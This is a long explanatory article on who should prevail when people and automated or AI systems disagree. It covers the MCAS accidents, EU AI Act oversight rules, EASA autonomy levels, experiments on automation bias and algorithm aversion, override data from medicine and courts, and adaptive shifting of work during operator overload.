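Both aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the plane was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. It used only one of the plane's two sensors for this. On both flights, that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

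The pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on the control column, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the investigators listed the lack of information and training among the accident's contributing factors.

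Pilots could also cut the power to the motor that MCAS used. Another crew had done this the day before the Lion Air crash, when the same plane had the same fault, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the controls by hand. They later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that it was a cause, but argued that the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to how the crew had handled the plane.

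Pilots formally had precedence throughout, since they could always switch MCAS off. But their first override expired after five seconds, and they had to know about a second one to keep the system off. By the time the Ethiopian crew used the second override, the plane was difficult to control. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the reading becomes too high, and is limited to what pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

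Neither TCAS nor MCAS was a learning AI; both followed rules that engineers had programmed. The accidents are therefore not evidence of how well a learned model judges a situation, but the same problems of deciding who prevails arise with any machine that can act against a person's decision.

### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system safely. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,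 training and authority.

Article 14 gives people the power to prevail but does not generally require them to approve each decision, so either a consent rule or a veto rule could comply. A veto that expires before anyone can read the message would probably not count as effective oversight, though courts and regulators have not yet settled how much time is enough.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

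These duties do not apply yet. The EU planned to introduce them in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. EU data-protection law already gives people some protection when an organisation makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. Where the law allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

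### The European aviation regulator's levels

The AI Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law, but the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own classification, which grades AI partly by how much authority the person keeps.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Person's authority | Closest model |
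|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provides information or suggests decisions | Full | Supplemental |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the person's direction | Full | Partnership |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Partnership, or replacement with monitoring |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the person steps in after an alert | Limited | Replacement |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Replacement |

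EASA calls all of level 2 "human-AI teaming", but the difference between 2A and 2B matters for whose judgement prevails. At 2B, the AI can make and carry out a decision while a person supervises, so the supervisor may have to notice a mistake before they can stop it.

EASA's detailed guidance of March 2024 covers machine learning only at levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, the agency published its first formal proposal for specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation and aligned it with the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The proposal does not bind manufacturers or airlines, and existing certification rules continue to apply.

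### Passing moral decisions to people

A common compromise is to give routine decisions to the AI and morally difficult ones to people. Van der Waa and colleagues tried this in a simulated pandemic, in which seven health professionals in the Netherlands sent patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. After practising alone, they worked with an AI that only gave advice, then with one that decided for some patients and passed others to them, and finally with one that decided everything while they watched. One participant missed the second version because of technical problems.

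The second and third AIs gave patients 3, 2 or 1 points for severe, average or mild symptoms. The AI then added or subtracted a quarter of a point according to whether the professional had said beforehand that they would favour patients of a certain age, profession, gender or family situation. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 went to a ward. If two patients tied for the last bed, the second AI passed both to the professional, who could also overrule its division of the other patients.

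The participants valued this power to overrule the AI, but most found it hard to keep track of everyone. Each bed the AI filled left one fewer for their own patients. They rarely had time to read the AI's explanations. All the participants were uncomfortable with the fully autonomous version, and they felt less responsible for patients when the AI made the decisions. The advice-only version was the favourite, though the paper's counts of how many preferred it range from three to all seven.

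The AI missed many moral decisions because it looked only for tied scores. If the professional had no preference about gender or family, a patient with average symptoms who matched the professional's preferences on age and profession would score 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, and the AI would send that patient to intensive care on its own. Favouring someone for their profession is a moral decision, even when nobody else has the same score. The professional had supplied the preference in advance, but none of the participants felt that filling in the questionnaire gave them control.

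The study had seven participants, who all tried the versions in the same order, so it is best read as a test of the design. It did not measure which version led to better triage. But it shows that an AI that hands over "the moral cases" has already decided which cases are moral, and someone needs to check that decision too.

### Should people always have the last word?

Gonzalez and colleagues argue that people must keep authority over consequential decisions because an AI cannot bear responsibility for harm. In safety-critical or value-laden work, they would limit the AI to organising information and pointing out inconsistencies. They are right that an AI cannot bear responsibility, but it does not follow that a person must have the final say in every such decision. Airlines remain responsible for their flights even though pilots have to follow collision-avoidance instructions from TCAS.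 Accountability requires someone who chose the rule, can find out how well it works and can change it, but that person does not have to prevail in every disagreement.

Context is a better reason to let people prevail, because they often know things the AI doesn't. An operator may know that a colleague is testing a sensor, for example. This supports overriding the AI only in particular cases. In the earlier example, the operator is right in only 45 of 140 disputes, so insisting every time brings accuracy down to 90%. If the operator insists in only 40 disputes, because they have information the AI lacks, and is right in 30 of them, accuracy rises to 97%. A plant could encourage selective overriding by asking operators to say what the AI has missed, except in emergencies, when they may not have time. The calculation assumes that people use the override well, and how they actually use it is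 a separate matter.

Contestability means that people affected by a decision can challenge it. Someone who has been refused a loan needs a person who will listen and can reverse the refusal, but the appeal can happen a week later. Letting human judgement prevail on appeal is enough if the decision is reversible, but not for a patient who has lost the last intensive-care bed.

The case for letting the machine prevail is strongest when a person cannot respond before a decision has to be made. Even then, speed justifies only actions where waiting would be worse than a mistake. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, also acted quickly, which made a faulty sensor more dangerous.

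Measured accuracy is also a good reason to let one side's judgement prevail, provided that the measurements still apply. An AI that was right on 95% of last year's alarms may do worse after the plant replaces its pumps, and its accuracy on ordinary alarms is weak evidence of how it will perform when a sensor fails. The plant would have to keep measuring who is right when operators and the AI disagree.

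If the AI keeps improving, letting the operator decide will sacrifice more and more accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time and the operator still 90%, with independent errors. The AI is then right in 92% of disputes, and few arbiters could do better. But if real and harmless alarms are equally common, an operator who wants to stop when the AI does not still has an 8% chance of being right. That is enough to justify stopping if a missed hazard does 50 times as much harm as a needless stop. The chance falls below the required 2% only when the AI is right about 99.8% of the time. People should therefore keep the power to stop the AI where stopping is safe, even long after it makes better decisions than they do.

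## What people do when they disagree with the AI

A precedence rule gives someone the right to decide, but that person still has to notice a mistake and act on it. Federal judges have full authority over their rulings, but judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants found made-up quotations and misstated case outcomes in them. *Due Processing*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a US policy group, blames over-reliance on AI. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that human review of AI output works only if reviewers are effective and consistent, which they are not always.

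People can also overuse their authority by overruling an AI that is right. Any piece of advice can therefore lead to four outcomes. The percentages in this table come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a laboratory experiment with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time.

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Rightly followed: 54.2% | Wrongly overruled: 20.8% |
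| AI wrong | Wrongly followed: 15.3% | Rightly overruled: 9.7% |

Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They had some ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, since they rejected 28% of the former and 39% of the latter. But even if they had found the right answer every time they rejected wrong advice, they would have been right only 63.9% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

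An override rate alone does not show whether people are using their authority well. Two hospitals could both report that doctors override 30% of alerts, even if doctors at one reject mostly bad alerts and doctors at the other reject mostly good ones.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues established automation bias in the 1990s. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid told them to do something that the gauges contradicted, they did it 65% of the time. Researchers call missing an event an error of omission and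 following a wrong instruction an error of commission.

Professionals made similar mistakes. In a simulator study, every pilot who received a false automated warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, though the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

Experience reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

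Some of this may be a response to advice in general. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a radiologist, according to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's judgement even when it is better than one's own. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their pay would depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it forecast better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

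In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. But these participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may start with high expectations of machines and lower them sharply after seeing errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues found this pattern with language models. Participants relied on the models heavily in early conversations, and less only once they had evidence of errors.

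### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

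Physicians given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about twice as large. Participants didn't have to look at the AI's answers, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it compares the effects of bad advice with those of good advice, but not with those of no advice.

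In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, either alone or with chatbot suggestions. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and chose how many would be wrong.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
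| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even poor chatbots helped on average, because the questions were hard and the caseworkers did badly alone. On the easiest questions, though, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. They also rejected a lot of good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot were right 65% of the time, compared with 22% for others working alone, but they could have scored 100% by agreeing every time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The caseworkers were told not to look anything up, so at work they might catch more wrong suggestions and accept more right ones.

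Deliberate errors may be easier or harder to notice than the mistakes a model makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own mistakes in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions unaided, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though the comparison was not randomised. Physicians adopted the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

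Physicians who thought that a source cited by the AI supported its wrong answer abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The physicians judged the support themselves, so these numbers do not prove that the citations persuaded them. Those who already found the wrong answer convincing might have been more likely to think that its sources supported it.

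Harm from following wrong advice was much rarer in a trial of lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that adopting a wrong AI answer made pathologists' answers worse in 0.2% of AI-assisted observations, compared with 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%) in the study by Chanda and colleagues. Neither percentage measures how well people resist bad advice, because people have fewer chances to be misled when the AI is more accurate.

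### Overrides at work

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-abuse hotline see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to investigate. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that they disagreed with the score about a third of the time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what staff did when a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could not see the correct score, so they must have noticed from other information that something was wrong.

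*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of decisions by a county's child welfare staff with what the algorithm alone would have decided. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points under the staff's decisions and would have been 20 under the algorithm's. The smaller gap is an improvement in one respect, but it doesn't show that staff found more of the children in danger.

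*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges in the study were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to conspicuous events. These results depend on statistical estimates because researchers cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

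Clinicians often override drug-safety alerts. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians had overridden 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, including 92% of those for allergy alerts but only 12% of those for alerts about doses in patients with poor kidney function. In intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) found 16.5 cases of actual or potential harm from a drug per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. These alerts mostly follow fixed rules and raise many false alarms, so clinicians might respond differently to a learned model.

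A hospital could make things worse by trying to lower its overall override rate, since most overrides of allergy alerts are sound. It would do better to withdraw the allergy alerts that doctors rightly ignore and find out why they ignore kidney alerts. A court could study what its best judges consider that the algorithm leaves out, instead of restricting every judge.

People can also stop consulting a system, and the override figures don't include those who do. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles.

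### A faulty tool or a difficult colleague

In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose that how people handle a disagreement with an AI depends on their mental model of it, meaning their idea of what it is and how it behaves. People who think of the AI as an advanced tool treat the disagreement as a technical question, while those who think of the AI as humanlike may treat it as a dispute between people about motives, roles or status.

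For the tool case, Matthews and colleagues use the Brunswik lens model, which describes a judgement as a weighted sum of cues. Suppose an operator and an AI both rate an alarm from its vibration score of 8 and its temperature score of 3, and a total of 6 or more means the alarm needs action. The operator gives vibration a weight of 0.7 and temperature 0.3, for a total of 6.5. The AI uses 0.4 and 0.6, for a total of 5.0. They disagree about whether to act, but they can check past faults to see which weights predicted best. If equal weights did, the total is 5.5 and the AI was right that the alarm needed no action.

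In the humanlike case, people reason with stories about causes, events and characters. Two stories may be incompatible, and averaging them makes no sense. An experienced operator might take the AI's correction as a challenge to their position on the shift. According to the theory, settling this kind of conflict requires the operator to trust the AI's competence and to believe that it is sincere and on the team's side.

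The most direct evidence is an experiment in which participants judged threats in simulated street scenes with a robot that disagreed with them most of the time. Some participants could question the robot and hear its reasons, and some also heard its "inner speech", a spoken version of its reasoning. Matthews and colleagues expected both features to increase trust and willingness to compromise, but both features reduced them. They suggest that conversation made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate, whereas participants in the other groups could accept it as a fallible tool.

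The researchers offered this explanation after seeing the result, and there are simpler ones. For instance, the robot's scripted reasons may have been unconvincing, giving people who heard more of them more cause to reject its judgement. Other experiments found different effects. Inner speech improved people's perceptions of physical robots when there was little conflict. In simulated air traffic control, people were more likely to accept recommendations from agents that were more humanlike and lower in rank.

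Parts of the theory have better support. Researchers who study human teams have long distinguished disagreements about a task from personal ones, and design features such as a voice make people think of machines as humanlike. In a survey using 20 security scenarios, people's trust in a robot's chemical analysis was distinct from their trust in its reading of people's behaviour, though the two were correlated. But Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that people's mental model of an AI changes how they reason and argue with it. Researchers also have no standard scale that separates the two kinds of trust, and no way to track which mental model someone is using from moment to moment. Much of the supporting work comes from military and security settings.

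The theory is therefore still a set of predictions. If it is right, explanations that help people correct an AI they treat as a tool could worsen disagreements with one they treat as a teammate, and employers should be careful about giving an AI adviser a personality.

### Time, blame and paperwork

People can usually accept an AI's answer with a click, but checking it takes time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to an AI as its answers become harder to verify. They may therefore check least in complicated cases, where mistakes are hardest to spot.

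Blame also affects the choice, because a worwho follows a wrong AI can point to the system, while one who overrules a right AI has to explain the harm alone. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in cases where a patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, they judged a doctor who followed it more leniently than one who rejected it. Rejecting a non-standard recommendation in favour of standard care gave the doctor no similar protection. The cases were hypothetical, but a doctor who expects jurors to think like this has a reason to follow the AI.

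Suppose there are two possible answers, and wrongly overruling the AI does as much harm as wrongly following it. The worker should overrule the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right. But if wrongly overruling it brings three times as much blame as wrongly following it, the worker is personally better off overruling only when the AI is at least 75% likely to be wrong. If every override also needs a written justification, which the worker dislikes a fifth as much as the blame for wrongly following the AI, the threshold rises to 80%. A purely self-interested worker would then follow the AI even when they think it is, say, 70% likely to be wrong.

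According to the R Street Institute, lawyers face sanctions and public embarrassment for AI errors in their filings, whereas judges have so far faced few formal consequences. A lawyer therefore has a stronger reason to distrust AI than a judge who relies on it for a ruling.

Asking people to justify overruling an AI discourages careless overrides and can reveal what the system has missed, but it is a mistake to ask for justification only then. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a later experiment (2000) that automation bias fell when people were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An employer could apply this by reviewing a random sample of agreements as well as overrides. The Allegheny staff overrode wrong scores even when they needed approval, so placing extra requirements only on overrides doesn't stop all the warranted ones, but the study doesn't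 show how many it prevented.

### Remedies

Explanations are the most obvious remedy, but they have a poor record. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who used a richer interface followed correct advice more often than those who used a simpler one (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%), but they rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). The richer explanations made people trust the AI more but didn't make them better at judging its advice. More trust can still help when the AI is right 75% of the time, as in this experiment, but it would do harm with an AI that was usually wrong.

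According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. With language models, the format of the answer may matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports large differences between formats, though neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly improved physicians' accuracy over having no AI.

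Forced delay and judging first both aim to make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested them with 199 people who chose replacements for ingredients in meals. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, some had to decide first, and some saw the suggestion only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People liked the designs less than the explanations, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Judging first can also make people reject good advice, which is why it did not clearly raise accuracy in the medical studies that compared advice given before and after a first judgment.

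Warnings and training have not been enough to make people reliably catch AI errors. Scientific American describes an experiment in which a warning about AI errors increased checking on one task but had no significant effect on mathematics problems. Some participants already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said they checked less because of the time limit, which imitated a work deadline. The planted errors still made the physicians in Pakistan less accurate, even though they had 20 hours of training.

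Telling people which answers to doubt looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested both cues together, so their separate effects are unknown. The traffic light may also work less well on ChatGPT's own mistakes, because other models are likely to detect planted errors but may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

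Giving people some control over an algorithm's forecasts seems to reduce algorithm aversion. In a later study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants adjust a model's forecasts, and many more chose to use it, even when they could change each forecast only slightly. Limiting people to small adjustments keeps them from doing much damage to a good forecast, but also from fixing a very bad one.

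Feedback is the only one of these remedies that can correct both too much trust and too little. Jones and colleagues had students discuss five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Among students who were told the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded 67% in the last conversation if it had been right in the earlier ones, and 21% if it had been wrong in them. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so students had not learned which models to distrust. In many workplaces, people learn the right answer months later or never. Employers can still provide some feedback by mixing in cases with known answers, including some the AI gets wrong, and showing each person the result immediately.

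## How work is shifted to the AI during overload

People are overloaded when work arrives faster than they can handle it to the required standard, which is also when they have the least time to check an AI. One response is to shift some of the work to the AI until the rush is over. This is called adaptive allocation if the system makes the shift and adaptable allocation if the person does. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) gives the aircraft autopilot as an example of adaptable allocation, because the pilot can change the level of automation at any time.

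In the plant control room, an adaptive system would go through six steps:

1. Measure the load, for instance by counting alarms.
2. Compare it with a threshold.
3. Choose how many alarms to move, and which ones.
4. Tell the operator what the AI has taken over.
5. Let the AI handle those alarms, and keep measuring.
6. Hand the work back when the load has fallen.

In the third step, the system can also move only part of the work on each alarm. The AI might diagnose the fault and leave the response to the operator, which keeps the operator better informed but frees less time. How much work to move is a separate choice from the trigger, the measured condition that starts a shift. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu varied both in an experiment that counted participants' errors. The trigger was either heart rate or performance, and the system moved either all or part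 of the function.

### How much to move

A simple formula gives the share of alarms to move:

share moved to the AI = 1 − (*k* × *m*) ÷ *a*, and never below zero.

Here *a* is the number of alarms arriving per hour, *m* is the number an operator can clear in an hour, and *k* is the highest acceptable share of the operator's time spent on alarms. If an operator can clear 30 alarms an hour and should be busy at most 80% of the time, they can take 0.8 × 30 = 24 alarms an hour, and the rest go to the AI.

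| Alarms per hour | Operator handles | AI handles | Share moved to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 24 | 16 | 40% |
| 80 | 24 | 56 | 70% |
| 120 | 24 | 96 | 80% |

The formula doesn't measure how well the AI handles the alarms it receives. In the earlier example of routing by difficulty, 70% of alarms were routine, and the AI handled those better than the operator did. If that proportion holds during a rush, the AI can be given only routine alarms until the rate passes 80 an hour. At 120 an hour, it must also take 12 unusual ones. It is right on 75% of unusual alarms, compared with 88% for the operator.

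The formula also counts no operator time for alarms given to the AI, although *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* cites evidence that a fully automated task becomes an extra monitoring task. At 30 alarms an hour, each takes the operator two minutes. Suppose there are 120 alarms an hour and the AI handles 96 of them. If checking each of its responses takes 15 seconds, the operator spends 24 minutes checking on top of the 48 already spent on alarms, which makes 72 minutes of work per hour. To stay within 48 minutes, the operator could handle only about 10 alarms and check the other 110. At 192 alarms an hour, checking alone would fill the 48 minutes.

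Finally, *m* tends to fall just when *a* rises, because alarms take longer to clear in a real emergency. If the operator can clear only 15 an hour, the AI's share at 120 alarms an hour should be 90%. A system still set to 30 would leave the operator with 24 alarms an hour, of which they could clear only 15.

### Choosing a trigger

| Trigger | Delay | Common causes of false activation |
|---|---|---|
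| Number or rate of tasks | Short | A burst of trivial tasks, or many alarms from one fault |
| Errors and slowness | Long, because the person is already struggling | One hard case, a deliberate pause, bad luck |
| Physiological signals | Usually short, but depends on the signal | Physical effort, stress about something else, a loose sensor |
| Predicted load | None if the forecast is right | A rush that never comes |

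Counting tasks is the simplest method, but a short counting period causes more false activations and a long one delays the response. Suppose a control room normally gets 12 alarms an hour, at random times, and work should move to the AI above 24 an hour. Three alarms in five minutes exceed that rate, and so do 13 in half an hour. By chance alone, 8% of normal five-minute periods contain at least three alarms, but only 0.9% of normal half-hours contain at least 13. If alarms jump to 40 an hour, the five-minute count reaches its threshold in about four minutes and the half-hour count in about 15. Real alarms often come in bursts, so false activations would be more common than these figures suggest.

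Errors are a poor trigger for shifting work to the AI when they are rare. If an operator gets 10% of alarms wrong normally and 20% when overloaded, a trigger set at three or more errors in ten alarms would be met 7% of the time under normal load and only 32% of the time under overload. The system must also detect mistakes immediately, which is possible for some physical work. Dickerson and colleagues describe an assembly system that tracks a worker's errors and completion times. A robot takes on more tasks if the worker's performance drops, and the system restores the original division once it improves.

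Workers may dislike having the AI take over when their performance drops. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combines 35 studies of adaptive automation and cites experiments in which these performance triggers sometimes made people feel more burdened, tired and anxious than other arrangements did. Some worried about the machine taking over when they made mistakes.

Physiological signals can reveal strain before errors appear. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell tested this in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (2007). While operators controlled simulated aircraft, a neural network estimated their mental workload from physiological recordings. Operators did better when help arrived at moments of high workload than when it came at random times or not at all. The comparison with random help shows that the timing made a difference. Thresholds fitted to each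 operator also worked better than one based on the group's average, so an employer would probably have to calibrate the system for every worker.

Pupils widen with mental effort, but their diameter may be of limited use as a signal for shifting work to the AI. Hilburn's air traffic research in *Dynamic Decision Aiding* found that pupil diameter in heavy traffic was about the same whether automation was always on or always off. It may have reached a ceiling, in which case a trigger based on it could not distinguish a heavy load from an impossible one. Hilburn used pupil diameter to measure workload, not to trigger shifts to automation, and still concluded from the physiological data that shifting tasks could help manage workload.

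Employers would also be collecting intimate data about their staff. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* (Khan, Tumrani and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 publications and proposes that such systems should have rules on consent and access to data, let workers question, correct or override important decisions, and operate safely when their sensors fail. Nobody has yet validated these design criteria as a standard.

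Johnson found the largest benefits with triggers based on the person's state, smaller ones with triggers based on events, and the smallest and least consistent with triggers based on performance. This ranking is only suggestive, because it draws on different experiments with different tasks. Counting tasks is probably still the best starting point for most workplaces, because it is cheap, quick and doesn't require anyone to wear a sensor.

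### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

Even when alarms average a steady 40 an hour, about 35% of five-minute periods contain fewer than three. A system that moved work to the AI at three alarms and returned it below three would keep switching back and forth, and the operator would soon lose track of who was handling what.

The remedy is to set a lower threshold for ending the shift than for starting it, which engineers call hysteresis. If the AI keeps the work until a whole five-minute period passes without an alarm, only about 4% of periods during the rush would end the shift too early. The disadvantage is that once alarms are back to 12 an hour, the AI keeps the work for another 14 minutes or so on average, until an empty period has passed.

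When deciding whether to hand alarms back to the operator, the system should also count all incoming alarms, including those the AI is handling. At 40 alarms an hour, an operator working alone would need 133% of the available time. When the AI takes 40% of the alarms, this drops to 80%. If the system measured only the operator's load, it would then hand the alarms back, even though they were still arriving at the same rate, and the load would return to 133%.

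### Who starts the shift

Adaptive allocation spares overloaded operators the decision to hand work to the AI. If they had to start the handover themselves, then with no time to spare they would have to notice that they were falling behind, choose which alarms to give away and pass them on. Some will notice too late, or won't want to admit that they need help.

Adaptable allocation avoids surprise because operators know what work they gave the AI. If the system moves an alarm and the operator misses the message, both may act on it, or the operator may later assume that the AI still has an alarm it has handed back. Johnson cites experiments in which people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the transfer of work. In a low-stress setting, however, one such experiment found that no arrangement was clearly better on the main task.

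*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* tested a hybrid approach in which the system shifted work by default, but operators could override it when they saw the need and had the time. In simulated robotic-arm tasks, the hybrid improved performance compared with fixed, adaptive and adaptable allocation.

The hybrid is a veto rule, because work shifts to the AI unless the operator objects. Johnson suggests a gentler consent rule, in which the system offers to step in and waits for an answer, but an operator who is too busy to answer gets no help. A better compromise might be for operators to consent in advance by choosing the threshold for shifting work and the kinds of alarm that the AI may take. The system could then act at once without surprising them.

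In any of these arrangements, the screen should show which alarms the AI is handling and why it took them. A message such as "Assisting because alarms exceed 24 an hour" would be enough to explain why.

### Returning work to keep people alert

The load formula sets an upper limit on the operator's work but no lower one. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping people's workload within a suitable range, since too little work can be as disastrous as too much. The automation should therefore do less when the operator has little to do.

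The classic experiment on this is by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants flew a simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In a second group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard did so. The engine task stayed automated throughout for the control groups.

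All the groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes with automation. When the automation resumed after the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than they had before. This would be a small burden for a plant, since people did the task manually for only a ninth of the total time.

The experiment doesn't show why the break helped. It may have renewed people's attention, or the practice may have taught them what an engine fault looks like, in which case a short training exercise might work just as well. The experiment also gave people more work, which is the opposite of overload relief. A plant that combined manual practice with overload relief would have to schedule the practice for a quiet period, because ten extra minutes of it during a rush would add to the overload.

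### What the reviews support

The benefits in Johnson's meta-analysis were small to medium. In Hedges' g, workload improved by about 0.50, trust by 0.40, task performance by 0.35 and safety-related measures, such as detecting critical events, by 0.30. The confidence intervals for performance (0.10 to 0.60) and safety (0.05 to 0.55) are wide, and several studies found no difference, usually when the workload was low or the fixed automation already worked well.

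The comparison groups included people working entirely by hand, so some of the improvement comes from having any automation. Johnson also counted a shift as adaptive even when the person started it. The overall averages therefore support shifting work during a task, but they don't show who should start the shift.

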